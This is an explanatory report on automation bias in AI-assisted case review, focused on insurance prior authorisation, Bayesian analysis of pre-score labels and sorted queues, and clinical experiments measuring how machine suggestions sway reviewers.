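# Automation bias in AI-assisted case review: how machine scores and pre-sorted queues shape human decisions

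## How cases are scored and sorted before a person reviews them

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots, who sometimes followed faulty automated advice or missed a fault because no alarm had sounded. It can also affect people who review cases. Health insurers, hospitals, courts and government offices increasingly use software to score or sort cases before a person decides them. Regulators and companies tend to treat that person as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, but a reviewer who mostly goes along with the software will catch few of them.

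In American health insurance, deciding whether care is medically necessary and covered is called utilisation management. The review can happen before the patient receives care (prior authorisation), during it (concurrent review) or afterwards (retrospective review), according to the health policy organisation KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Under prior authorisation, the insurer must approve the care in advance.

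### One request, from submission to appeal

In an invented but ordinary case, a patient has had back pain for a month, and her doctor wants an MRI scan of her lower spine. The insurer's criteria allow the scan after six weeks of physical therapy, or immediately if there is a warning sign such as growing weakness in a leg. She has done four weeks of therapy, but a note on page 31 of her records says her left leg has started to give way.

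The doctor's office sends the insurer a diagnosis, a procedure code and supporting records by fax or electronic portal. Insurers lack direct access to patients' charts, so they depend on these submissions, which non-clinical staff often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026).

Software then checks the request. The simpler kind follows if-then rules, such as approving a request if the form shows six weeks of therapy. The other kind is a statistical model. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the US state insurance regulators, collected insurers' own descriptions of such tools in its *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. One vendor's model looks for patterns in past authorisations that clinicians reviewed and estimates the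 probability that a new request meets the standard of medical necessity. If the probability is above a set threshold, the request goes through. Both kinds of software produce a pre-score, a number or category assigned to the case before anyone has looked at it.

A request that passes can be approved without anyone reading the file. Some vendors report median approval times as short as 29 seconds, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The MRI request would probably not pass, since the form shows four weeks of therapy and a simple rule would not take page 31 into account. The insurer would then pend the case, or set it aside for human review, and might ask the doctor for more documents.

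At many insurers a nurse takes the pended case first. The nurse compares the file with the criteria and can approve the request, but normally cannot refuse it on medical grounds. Doubtful cases go up to a physician, who approves the request, approves less than the doctor asked for, or denies it. A denial or reduction on medical grounds is an adverse determination. (Insurers also issue administrative denials, for instance because the form is incomplete or the provider is outside the plan's network. One state told MACPAC that its system issues some of these automatically.)

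The nurse's and physician's reviews are not fully independent. The file may already contain the nurse's recommendation when the physician opens it, and the nurse may have seen the pre-score before reading anything else. Although two people have handled the case, perhaps only one of them, or neither, has read as far as page 31.

When an insurer denies a request, it sends a letter explaining why. The patient or doctor can appeal, first to the insurer and then, if the patient has private coverage, to an independent reviewer. Insurers approve most requests. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover many older Americans, approved more than 93% of prior authorisation requests from 2019 to 2023, Stanford Health Policy reports.

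### Four points where software can influence the reviewer

Insurers commonly say that their software can approve a request or refer it to a clinician, but cannot refuse it. The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed said so consistently, and one insurer told NAIC that its model was meant to approve a request or send it for ordinary human review, "NOT to deny authorizations". Under this design, only a person can deny a request on medical grounds, but the software can still affect what that person does in at least four ways.

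Software can determine which cases reach a person. Suppose that 93 of every 100 requests deserve approval, and that the software correctly approves 70 of them on its own. The reviewer then sees 30 requests, of which 7 deserve denial, so the share of deniable cases rises from 7% to 23% even though the patients and criteria have not changed. This shift can alter how many cases a reviewer catches and misses (the prevalence effect). The reviewer can also infer from a case's arrival that the software did not approve it. Interviewees told MACPAC that automating the simple approvals leaves reviewers more time for complex requests, but whether reviewers get that time depends on how many cases the insurer then expects them to close.

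The order of the queue matters too. Software can put urgent requests first, group similar ones together, or send a drug request to a pharmacist. MACPAC's interviewees described such routing as a main use of automation, and programs that categorise and route requests are much older than current AI. Most routing is probably harmless or helpful, but a reviewer who gets twenty weak requests in a row may read the twenty-first differently, and marking a queue for quick handling encourages reviewers to spend less time on each request. In this report, a pre-sorted queue is any worklist for which software has set the contents, order or level of review.

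When the reviewer opens the MRI request, the top of the screen may also show a sorting label, such as "likely not met", which is a pre-score in the form of a category. NAIC asked insurers what share of their models act without human intervention, suggest an answer to a human, or supply information without suggesting an answer. Of the 84 that answered, 57 said at least some of their models suggest an answer, so this is a common way for insurers to use them. The figure covers everything from fraud detection to marketing, however, so it doesn't show how many nurses and physicians see a suggested answer when they review a request for care.

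The summary of the file is probably the hardest of the four to notice. One insurer told NAIC about a tool that may extract information from scanned clinical documents and display it so that a clinician can review the case more efficiently; the clinician must still review and edit the output. Others were exploring models that summarise clinical notes. A summary can affect the result without recommending anything. If it lists the four weeks of therapy but omits the weak leg, a careful nurse who reads every word will still reach the wrong answer. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that reviewers may start with a preconceived idea of the right answer when AI tools assemble and summarise the evidence. They would have insurers attest that, for complex requests, no AI tool has curated a summary and recommended a denial before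 the medical professional assesses the case. They infer this risk from how the tools work and do not measure how often it occurs.

### Names for the errors

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term automation bias, divided it into two kinds of error. An error of commission means following wrong advice, as when the physician sees the note about the weak leg but still denies the scan because the label reads "likely not met". An error of omission means missing something because the automation did not flag it, as when the summary leaves out the weak leg and the nurse never looks for it in the records. Hiding the label might prevent the physician's error, but it would not help the nurse, who needs a reason to open the file.

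Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1974, is an older and more general idea than automation bias. A first value pulls later judgements towards it, even when people know they should adjust away from it. For example, a physician who would have put the chance that an MRI request meets the criteria at 70% might see a machine score of 20% and settle on 45%. This effect doesn't require any particular trust in machines, and a colleague's pencilled guess might do the same.

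Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, automation neglect, which is giving accurate automated output too little weight. For example, the software correctly highlights page 31, but the nurse ignores the highlight because last week's were useless. A reviewer who often overrides the software is therefore not necessarily a good one, and a remedy for automation bias can cause automation neglect.

Review depth is how much of a case the reviewer examines, which an insurer can measure by time spent, documents opened or evidence cited. One physician might spend twelve minutes on the MRI request and open the therapy notes, while another spends one minute on the summary and signs. A short review can be appropriate, since some requests clearly should or shouldn't be approved. But it is a warning sign when reviewers examine cases with a particular label less closely, regardless of how difficult the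 cases are. At least one insurer has told the NAIC that its monitoring can include tools that track decision timing to detect potential automation bias.

### How common the tools are

The NAIC survey is the best available count of health insurers using AI. Sixteen states sent it to large insurers in October 2024 and asked for answers by January 2025. Of the 93 companies counted, all of which sold major medical or student health plans, 78 (84%) used AI or machine learning for some purpose. In the often-repeated breakdown from Mello and colleagues, 37% reported using AI for prior authorisation, 44% for claims and 56% for utilisation management in a broad sense.

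Those three percentages match the survey's counts only if they include insurers that expected to start within a year as well as those that already had a system running.

| Area | Already in production | Expected within a year | Both, as a share of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 18 (19%) | 16 | 37% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 (33%) | 10 | 44% |
| Utilisation, severity and quality management | 42 (45%) | 10 | 56% |

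So about a fifth of these insurers, rather than over a third, reported a working AI system for prior authorisation at the time. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a regulators' memo on the same data, instead gives 29%, which fits the same 18 insurers divided by the 62 that were using or planning to use AI in that area. All these figures are rough, because the survey's answers are not entirely consistent. In the questions about individual policies, 29 insurers reported having AI in production to review prior authorisations for approval, which is hard to reconcile with 18 for prior authorisation as a whole.

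The 56% is easy to misread because "utilisation management" included many activities that have nothing to do with refusing care. Of the 54 insurers that used AI for utilisation management in individual policies, or were planning or exploring such use, 42 named preventing hospital readmissions and 39 named wellness. Only 24 named prospective review, and 14 named concurrent review.

Fewer insurers use AI to review prior authorisations for denial than for approval. Of 76 insurers with individual policies, nine were using, planning or exploring it for denial, and four of those had it in production. The wording doesn't make clear whether the software issued denials or only proposed them to a clinician, though the second possibility is more relevant to automation bias.

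The survey probably understates how many cases arrive with a pre-score, for two reasons. First, its definition of AI excludes scorecards that map a person's characteristics to a decision by fixed rules, but the states and plans that MACPAC interviewed relied most often on rules-based algorithms. A reviewer who sees "criteria not met" may not know or care which kind of program produced it. Second, the answers are almost two years old and do not cover Medicare or Medicaid business. Since then, the federal government has begun its own pilot in traditional Medicare, the WISeR model, which runs in six states, according to KFF. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) describes the model as combining AI with human clinical review.

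### What the evidence has to show

Adoption figures don't measure how the tools affect decisions. MACPAC reported in June 2026 that no study had yet compared rates of denial, or of wrongful denial, with and without automation. It also warned that human review may fail as a protection if reviewers are not thorough, or if how a request is presented biases them towards the automated answer.

Testing that warning means asking, for each case, whether the reviewer would have decided differently without the score and, if so, whether the decision they made with it was wrong.

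The rate at which reviewers agree with the software doesn't show whether the software changed their decisions or whether any changes were improvements. Suppose reviewers see 100 requests labeled "likely not met" and deny 90 of them. That could be deference, meaning that they adopted the machine's answer without judging the case independently, or the label could be right most of the time. Now suppose we knew that the same reviewers would have denied 80 without the label, and that the label turned ten approvals into denials. With the same 90% agreement rate, the label could have mostly corrected human mistakes, if eight of those ten requests failed the criteria, or mostly caused new ones, if eight met them.

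Answering the first question therefore requires a comparison, ideally of the same or similar cases with and without the score. Answering the second requires a standard of correctness. In utilisation management, the natural standard is whether the file meets the plan's written criteria, which is a narrower question than whether the patient would benefit from the scan. Even by that standard, two careful physicians can read the same 40 pages and disagree about whether a leg that "gives way" counts as growing weakness. If a label changes the decision in such a case from one defensible answer to the other, the software has influenced the decision, but it is not obvious that anyone has made an error.

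## Why a label or a sorted queue can change a decision

A label that is usually right is evidence about the case, so a sensible reviewer will give it some weight. To call its influence a bias, we need a standard for how much weight it should have had. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives how likely a person should consider a conclusion after combining what they already knew with new evidence.

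### How much a label should count

Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests do not meet the insurer's criteria. The software labels 80% of those 200 "likely not met" and mistakenly gives the same label to 10% of the other 800. It therefore flags 240 requests, 80 of which qualify.

The calculation is easiest in odds. Before anyone looks at a request, the odds that it fails the criteria are 200 to 800, or 0.25. The label is eight times as common among failing requests as among qualifying ones (80% against 10%), so its likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the two, by Bayes' rule, gives odds of 2, or a probability of 67%, which matches the 160 failing requests among the 240 flagged.

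The reviewer then opens the file and finds something like the note about the weak leg in the MRI request. Suppose that, among flagged requests, such a finding is nine times as common in those that qualify as in those that fail. The odds of "not met" fall from 2 to 2/9, which is a probability of 18%. Without the label, the same finding would have left the probability at about 3%. The reviewer is right to be less sure that the request qualifies because of the label, but should still approve it if a wrongful denial is as bad as a wrongful approval.

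A reviewer who follows this rule will sometimes be wrong, since 18 of every 100 such requests do fail the criteria. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They object to the common definition of appropriate reliance, which is following the machine when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, because nobody can do that without hindsight. They split the shortfall from the ideal into the part caused by following the machine too often or too rarely overall and the part caused by following it in the wrong cases. A reviewer could override a plausible number of labels, such as 80 of the 240, and still do badly by choosing the wrong ones.

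### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds new information. Suppose the insurer's system also shows an AI-written summary concluding that the request appears not to meet the criteria, and that this conclusion repeats the label's information. The correct probability is still 18%. A reviewer who treats the summary as independent evidence multiplies by 8 again, gets odds of 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%, and denies the request. If a nurse has also copied the label into a recommendation, a physician who counts the label, summary and recommendation separately gets 93%, even though all three contain the same evidence.

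Even a partial error can change the decision. A reviewer who gives the summary half the weight of a fresh label reaches 39%, and the decision flips when that weight is a little under three-quarters. The error can also occur without a summary. If the software and the nurse both read "four weeks of therapy" on the form, the label and her own impression both reflect that fact, and she may count it against the patient twice.

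Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when it makes advice harmful. In the model, the benefit of a machine's advice is the value of the information it adds to the person's own, minus a penalty for combining the two sets of information badly. When the machine's evidence overlaps little with the person's, advice helps even someone who ignores the overlap. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, while advice from a strong one improves them. With high overlap, the penalty is so large that the decision should be left to either the person or the machine alone.

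*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, separates awareness of the overlap from trust in the machine. It shows that a more capable machine can make people less accurate if they give it full weight, ignore the overlap, and already have more than half of its evidence. It also shows that distrust can protect against error. In the example above, a reviewer who counts the label twice but gives it half weight each time ends up at exactly 18%. Training that persuaded this reviewer to trust the software fully, without mentioning the overlap, would produce the wrongful denial.

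The best evidence on whether professionals make this mistake comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's probability for each condition, and compared the answers with the pooled opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced it when the probability was intermediate.

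To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist's final log-odds are a weighted sum of the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own. An ideal reasoner gives both a weight of 1. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading, which is strong automation neglect. In the model that fitted best, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Neglect alone can't explain why the AI did harm, because someone who only underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so any decision they change improves.

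So the same people gave the machine too little weight and counted its evidence twice. Kong and colleagues found similar underweighting in a very different setting. In their study, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older chatbots. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The chatbots overlapped too little with the people for the data to show much about double counting. These results count against any simple claim that people defer to machines. But the settings had no employer's quota or penalty for disagreeing, and a probability from 0 to 100 may not affect a reader in the same way as the words "likely not met".

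### How much evidence a denial should take

A reviewer with a probability in mind still needs a rule for when to deny. Signal detection theory describes such decisions in terms of sensitivity and a criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell failing requests from qualifying ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the reviewer demands before denying. Two physicians with the same sensitivity can have very different denial rates because one demands more evidence than the other.

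The best criterion depends on the mix of cases. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer should deny a request when the evidence in the file favours "not met" by a factor greater than the ratio of qualifying to failing requests in the pile. Sorting the 1,000 requests by label changes that ratio greatly.

| Pile | Qualify | Fail | Ideal threshold for denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted queue | 800 | 200 | 4 |
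| Flagged "likely not met" | 80 | 160 | 0.5 |
| Not flagged | 720 | 40 | 18 |

A file that favours denial 3 to 1 should therefore lead to approval in the unsorted queue and to denial in the flagged pile. The flagged pile's threshold of 0.5 is harder to accept, because it means denying some patients whose own files lean slightly towards coverage. That threshold assumes that wrongful denials and wrongful approvals are equally bad. If a wrongful denial is twice as bad, all three thresholds double, and the reviewer of the flagged pile should decide whichever way the file leans. People do not always treat the two kinds of error as equal. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study acted as if a false alarm was half as bad as a missed finding.

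Some shift in the criterion is therefore correct, and the gains can be large. For example, a fairly good reviewer might see evidence that differs by two standard deviations, on average, between failing and qualifying files. Assume that within each of these two groups, the reviewer's reading of a file is independent of its label. If both kinds of mistake are still equally bad, the expected mistakes in 1,000 requests are as follows.

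| How the reviewer uses the label | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 36 | 76 | 112 |
| Adjusts the threshold ideally | 26 | 41 | 67 |
| Copies it | 80 | 40 | 120 |

Reviewers who use the label well make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Reviewers who copy it make about as many mistakes as those who ignore it, but more than twice as many patients wrongly lose coverage. The label's effect in practice depends on where real reviewers fall between the second and third rows.

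### The prevalence effect

The best-known evidence that people shift their criterion comes from visual search. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in artificial baggage scans. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets the volunteers missed rose fourfold. Some of these misses may be motor errors, since people who repeatedly press "absent" start to press it too fast.

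*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The true effect may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported bigger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

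A large shift can be correct. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal threshold rises from 1 to 99 when prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, so even a perfect reasoner would miss more targets. The fourfold increase in misses is alarming at an airport because a missed weapon is much worse than an unnecessary bag search. Caruso and colleagues compared people at low prevalence with people at medium prevalence, not with an ideal observer, so their average doesn't show whether people shift too far.

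In a flagged pile, the effect should run the other way, with reviewers becoming quicker to deny because failing requests are common. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar effect in breast radiologists, who found more cancers and raised more false alarms when half the women on their list had cancer. Reviewers can become too quick to deny if they count the label twice, first by becoming readier to deny because most requests in the pile fail, and then by treating the label on each request as new evidence against it. The label is what put the request in the pile, so the pile's failure rate already reflects it.

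Feedback complicates the comparison with insurance. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was much larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. The shift can reverse when people sort items into categories without feedback, because they stretch a category to include borderline items as clear examples become rare. An insurance reviewer seldom learns which decisions were wrong, since most denials are not appealed and the reviewer may never hear the outcome of an appeal. A reviewer whose queue has fewer and fewer bad requests might therefore become more lenient, as in the baggage studies, or start finding fault with requests that would once have passed, so the direction should be measured rather than assumed.

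### Why reviewers read less when the tool is usually right

A label can change how much of the file a reviewer reads, as well as how they weigh it. Visual search researchers describe a second threshold for how long a person keeps looking before giving up. In case review, this corresponds to how much of the file the reviewer reads before deciding, and a label can lower it.

Suppose that reading a full file takes 12 minutes. In the flagged pile one label in three is wrong, so a perfect reader would find a mistake about every 36 minutes. In the unflagged pile only one request in 19 should have been flagged, so finding a mistake would take nearly four hours. A reviewer who must close 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and will save time on the files where checking seems least likely to find a mistake. As the software becomes more accurate, the reviewer goes longer between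 mistakes and checking feels more pointless. A reviewer who stops checking also stops collecting the evidence that would show when the software had got worse.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. They reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Attention also links the two kinds of error in the MRI example. The nurse who never looks for page 31 has stopped searching too soon, and the physician who reads the note but denies the scan may not have taken the note in. On this account, reminding reviewers to stay alert is unlikely to help much if their workload stays the same.

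Newer evidence on time pressure is broadly consistent with this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one, and more when they were hurried. In about 7% of consultations, they dropped a correct judgement and followed wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

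Rosbach and colleagues interpret the weight the experts gave to the AI's number as anchoring. Some of that weight could be reasonable, because two independent and equally accurate estimates should get equal weight, and a hurried estimate should get less. The experts were also more accurate overall with the AI than without it.

Reviewers do not always read less when they have a machine's prediction. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists spent about as long on a case with the AI's prediction as without it, even though the companies that employed them paid per case. But they had no quota of cases to close, and they had to give a probability for each condition, which is harder to do without thinking than agreeing with a label.

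### Incentives and the cost of disagreeing

A reviewer can also make a bad decision based on an accurate belief. The flagged request discussed earlier has an 18% chance of failing the criteria. If a wrongful approval would get the reviewer into five times as much trouble as a wrongful denial, the reviewer can protect themselves by denying any request with more than about a 17% chance of failing. They would therefore deny this one, even though it probably qualifies. Teaching this reviewer about automation bias would not help, because they have read the evidence correctly.

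Employers can unintentionally make it easier and safer for reviewers to agree with the software than to disagree. If agreeing with the label takes one click and disagreeing takes a written explanation, every override takes a few minutes that the reviewer could have spent meeting the day's quota. If supervisors examine only the cases in which the reviewer and the software disagree, they won't catch the cases in which both are wrong in the same way. Supervisors can counter this pressure to agree by checking a sample of all decisions against the case files, because reviewers can then get into trouble for agreeing too.

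Rewarding accuracy doesn't address every cause of error. Agarwal and colleagues offered randomly chosen radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accurate answers, and it made no significant difference. Double counting could explain this result, because people who don't realise that two pieces of evidence overlap can't correct for it by trying harder. A bonus might do more for reviewers who skip pages, but the experiment did not test that.

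### How the pending threshold changes the number of denials

Sorting can change the number of denials even if reviewers never see a label. Suppose software automatically approves 600 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 400 to reviewers, who deny 15% of them, or 60. The insurer then raises the score a request needs for automatic approval, so the software sends 600 to reviewers. If they still deny 15%, there are 90 denials, although the patients and criteria are the same. eviCore, a company that reviews requests for insurers, has used an adjustable threshold of this kind.

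Whether the extra 30 denials are justified depends on how many of the 200 additional requests fail the criteria. The software used to classify these requests as safe to approve, so a smaller share of them should fail. If ten do, and the original 60 denials were correct, reviewers who made no mistakes would now deny 70 requests, or just under 12% of those they see. If reviewers still denied 15%, 20 of the denials would be wrong. The rate could stay at 15% because reviewers are used to denying about that share, or because they assume something is wrong with any request the software didn't approve.

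Reviewers with steady standards would also wrongly deny some requests, because they make mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier table who ignored the label wrongly denied 4.5% of qualifying requests and correctly denied 62% of failing ones. At those rates, the reviewer would make about nine wrongful denials and six correct ones among the additional 200 requests. All nine of those wrongly denied patients would have received their care under automatic approval.

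An insurer can truthfully say that its software never denies a request and that its reviewers decide each case without seeing a score, even though the software's setting determines how many patients the insurer refuses. An experiment that hid the label from half the reviewers would not detect this effect, because both groups would review the same cases, the ones the software held for review.

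## Experiments in which clinicians see a machine's category

In the best-known experiment on how a visible label changes a professional's answer, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to read, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. No real AI was involved, so the researchers could decide which suggestions would be wrong.

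The categories came from BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Roughly, 1 and 2 mean nothing looks suspicious and the woman can return to routine screening, 3 means she should have another scan fairly soon, and 4 and 5 mean she probably needs a biopsy. A BI-RADS category largely determines what happens to the patient next, although it is not a diagnosis. In that respect it resembles a sorting label such as "likely not met".

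The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from a 2023 press release by the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
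| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares correct suggestions with incorrect ones but has no unaided readings to compare them with. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and incorrect ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have got 40% right, correct suggestions raised it by about 40 points and incorrect ones lowered it by about 20. The suggestions clearly had a large influence, but we can't tell how much of it was harmful.

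The scoring also gave no credit to a radiologist who chose category 2 instead of 1, although both categories send the woman back to routine screening.

### How often the machine is wrong

In the experiment, 30% of the suggestions for the 40 test mammograms were wrong, and the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the mammograms right overall. If only 2.3% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had been just as easily misled, they would have got about 78% right, close to the 80% they got right when the suggestions were correct. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how many mistakes a more accurate tool would cause.

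*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which readers diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). The readers went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings and became less accurate in 32. By the trial's strict definition, they had adopted the AI's mistake in 12 of those 32, or a tenth of the 120 readings in which the AI was wrong. That share is far lower than one might expect from the mammography experiment.

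The two tasks differ too much to show whether the lower error rate explains the difference. Readers could be easier to mislead when errors are rare, because they have less reason to check. Frequent errors give readers a reason to distrust the tool, but only if they notice some of the errors. The mammography readers may have stopped checking because they had seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

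### False marks and missed findings

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) included the unaided comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial software and once without. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless vessel as an aneurysm. The researchers showed the radiologists five correct examples beforehand to build trust in the software, and told them to look at its marks first.

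The three least experienced readers had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less. Of 30 spots that the software falsely marked, they rated 19 as certainly not an aneurysm when reading without it, but only 7 when reading with it. The number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended for these spots rose from 9 to 21. The three moderately experienced readers gave the "certainly not" rating 18 times without the software and 14 times with it, and the three most experienced gave it 19 times in both rounds.

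The marks also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. Hiding the marks from these readers would have spared some patients an unnecessary scan but left almost a third of the aneurysms undetected.

All three groups read faster with the software. The average time per scan fell from 179 to 136 seconds, even though so many scans contained a false mark. The faster reading could be harmless, since the marks told readers where to look. It would be more worrying if readers were skipping the unmarked parts of the scan, and many said they trusted the software not to miss much. Kim and colleagues did not test what happened when the software missed an aneurysm.

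Another mammography study did test missed findings, and it also tracked the radiologists' eyes. When the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, according to the trade news site AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The suggestion apparently made them examine the image less closely, as well as affecting how they interpreted what they saw. Missing a cancer in this way is an error of omission, like the nurse's in the MRI example.

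### When a pull changes the decision

A machine's number can influence a reviewer without changing the decision. Rosbach and colleagues measured the two effects separately in their tumour-cell experiment. For anchoring, they estimated how far the AI's number pulled the expert's final estimate. For automation bias, they used a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. They counted a case only if the expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert's final estimate was also on the wrong side.

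The AI's estimate strongly influenced the experts' final estimates, with a weight of 0.44 compared with 0.55 for their own earlier estimates. But the experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assisted estimates. They were wrong to switch in 38 of these, which is the 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560), and right in the other 29.

A machine's score can strongly shift experts' estimates yet change few decisions, because an estimate can move a long way without crossing the threshold. If experts give their own estimate and the score equal weight, one who thinks 10% and sees 30% settles on 20%, which is still below the threshold. One who thinks 21% and sees 35% moves less, to 28%, but crosses the threshold and changes the decision. Anchoring on a pre-score should therefore matter most in borderline cases, where a reviewer is least likely to notice an error.

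The 7% could overstate or understate the risk. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group read the images twice without the AI, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. But in many of the 560 estimates, the AI was on the correct side of the threshold and could not have caused this error, so the rate among the rest must be higher.

### Written advice

Coverage reviewers mostly read text, so experiments with written cases are closer to their work. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 invented breast imaging reports. Each report came with an AI's percentage estimate of cancer risk and a statement interpreting it. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that differed from it by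 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version.

Ten of the residents were early in their training. They recommended the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was sensible and in 45% when it was misleading. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The other ten had completed a rotation in breast imaging, and the misleading estimates barely affected them (91% versus 89%).

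The early-stage residents did not fully believe the misleading estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 1 from the advanced residents. Doubt was evidently not enough to stop them from following the AI when they had no firm view of their own. Some of their mistakes may have had little to do with the AI, since they chose the right group of BI-RADS categories in only 57% of cases even when the estimate was sensible.

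Training people about AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

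This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the physicians with unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That average covers all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, which makes the result more striking. But the trial compares good advice with bad, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better with none. All of them had also taken the course, which may have reduced the effect.

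A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), suggests that written advice is more persuasive when its cited sources seem to support it. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and its help raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. They also judged whether the sources cited with each answer supported it. Physicians who had been wrong alone accepted correct advice 77% of the time when at least one source seemed to support it, against 34% when none did. But those who had been right alone resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when at least one source seemed to support it, against 92% when none did.

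The physicians rated the sources themselves, and those already convinced by an answer may have rated its sources more generously, so cause and effect are hard to separate. But if citations even partly help persuade physicians, an AI summary that quotes the insurer's criteria and gives page numbers could be harder to disagree with than a bare "likely not met", including when the summary is wrong.

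### Form, timing and experience

The experiments differ in several ways that might matter.

| Study | What readers saw | When they saw it | How often it was wrong | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Category | While reading the image | 12 of 40 suggestions | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Marks on the scan | Before the unmarked scan | False mark in half of scans | Yes |
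| Rosbach and colleagues | Percentage | Two weeks or more after their own estimate | Large errors in about half of images | Yes |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Percentage and interpretation | With the written case | Half of estimates | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | Written recommendations | When they chose to look | 3 of 6 for one group, unaltered for the other | No |

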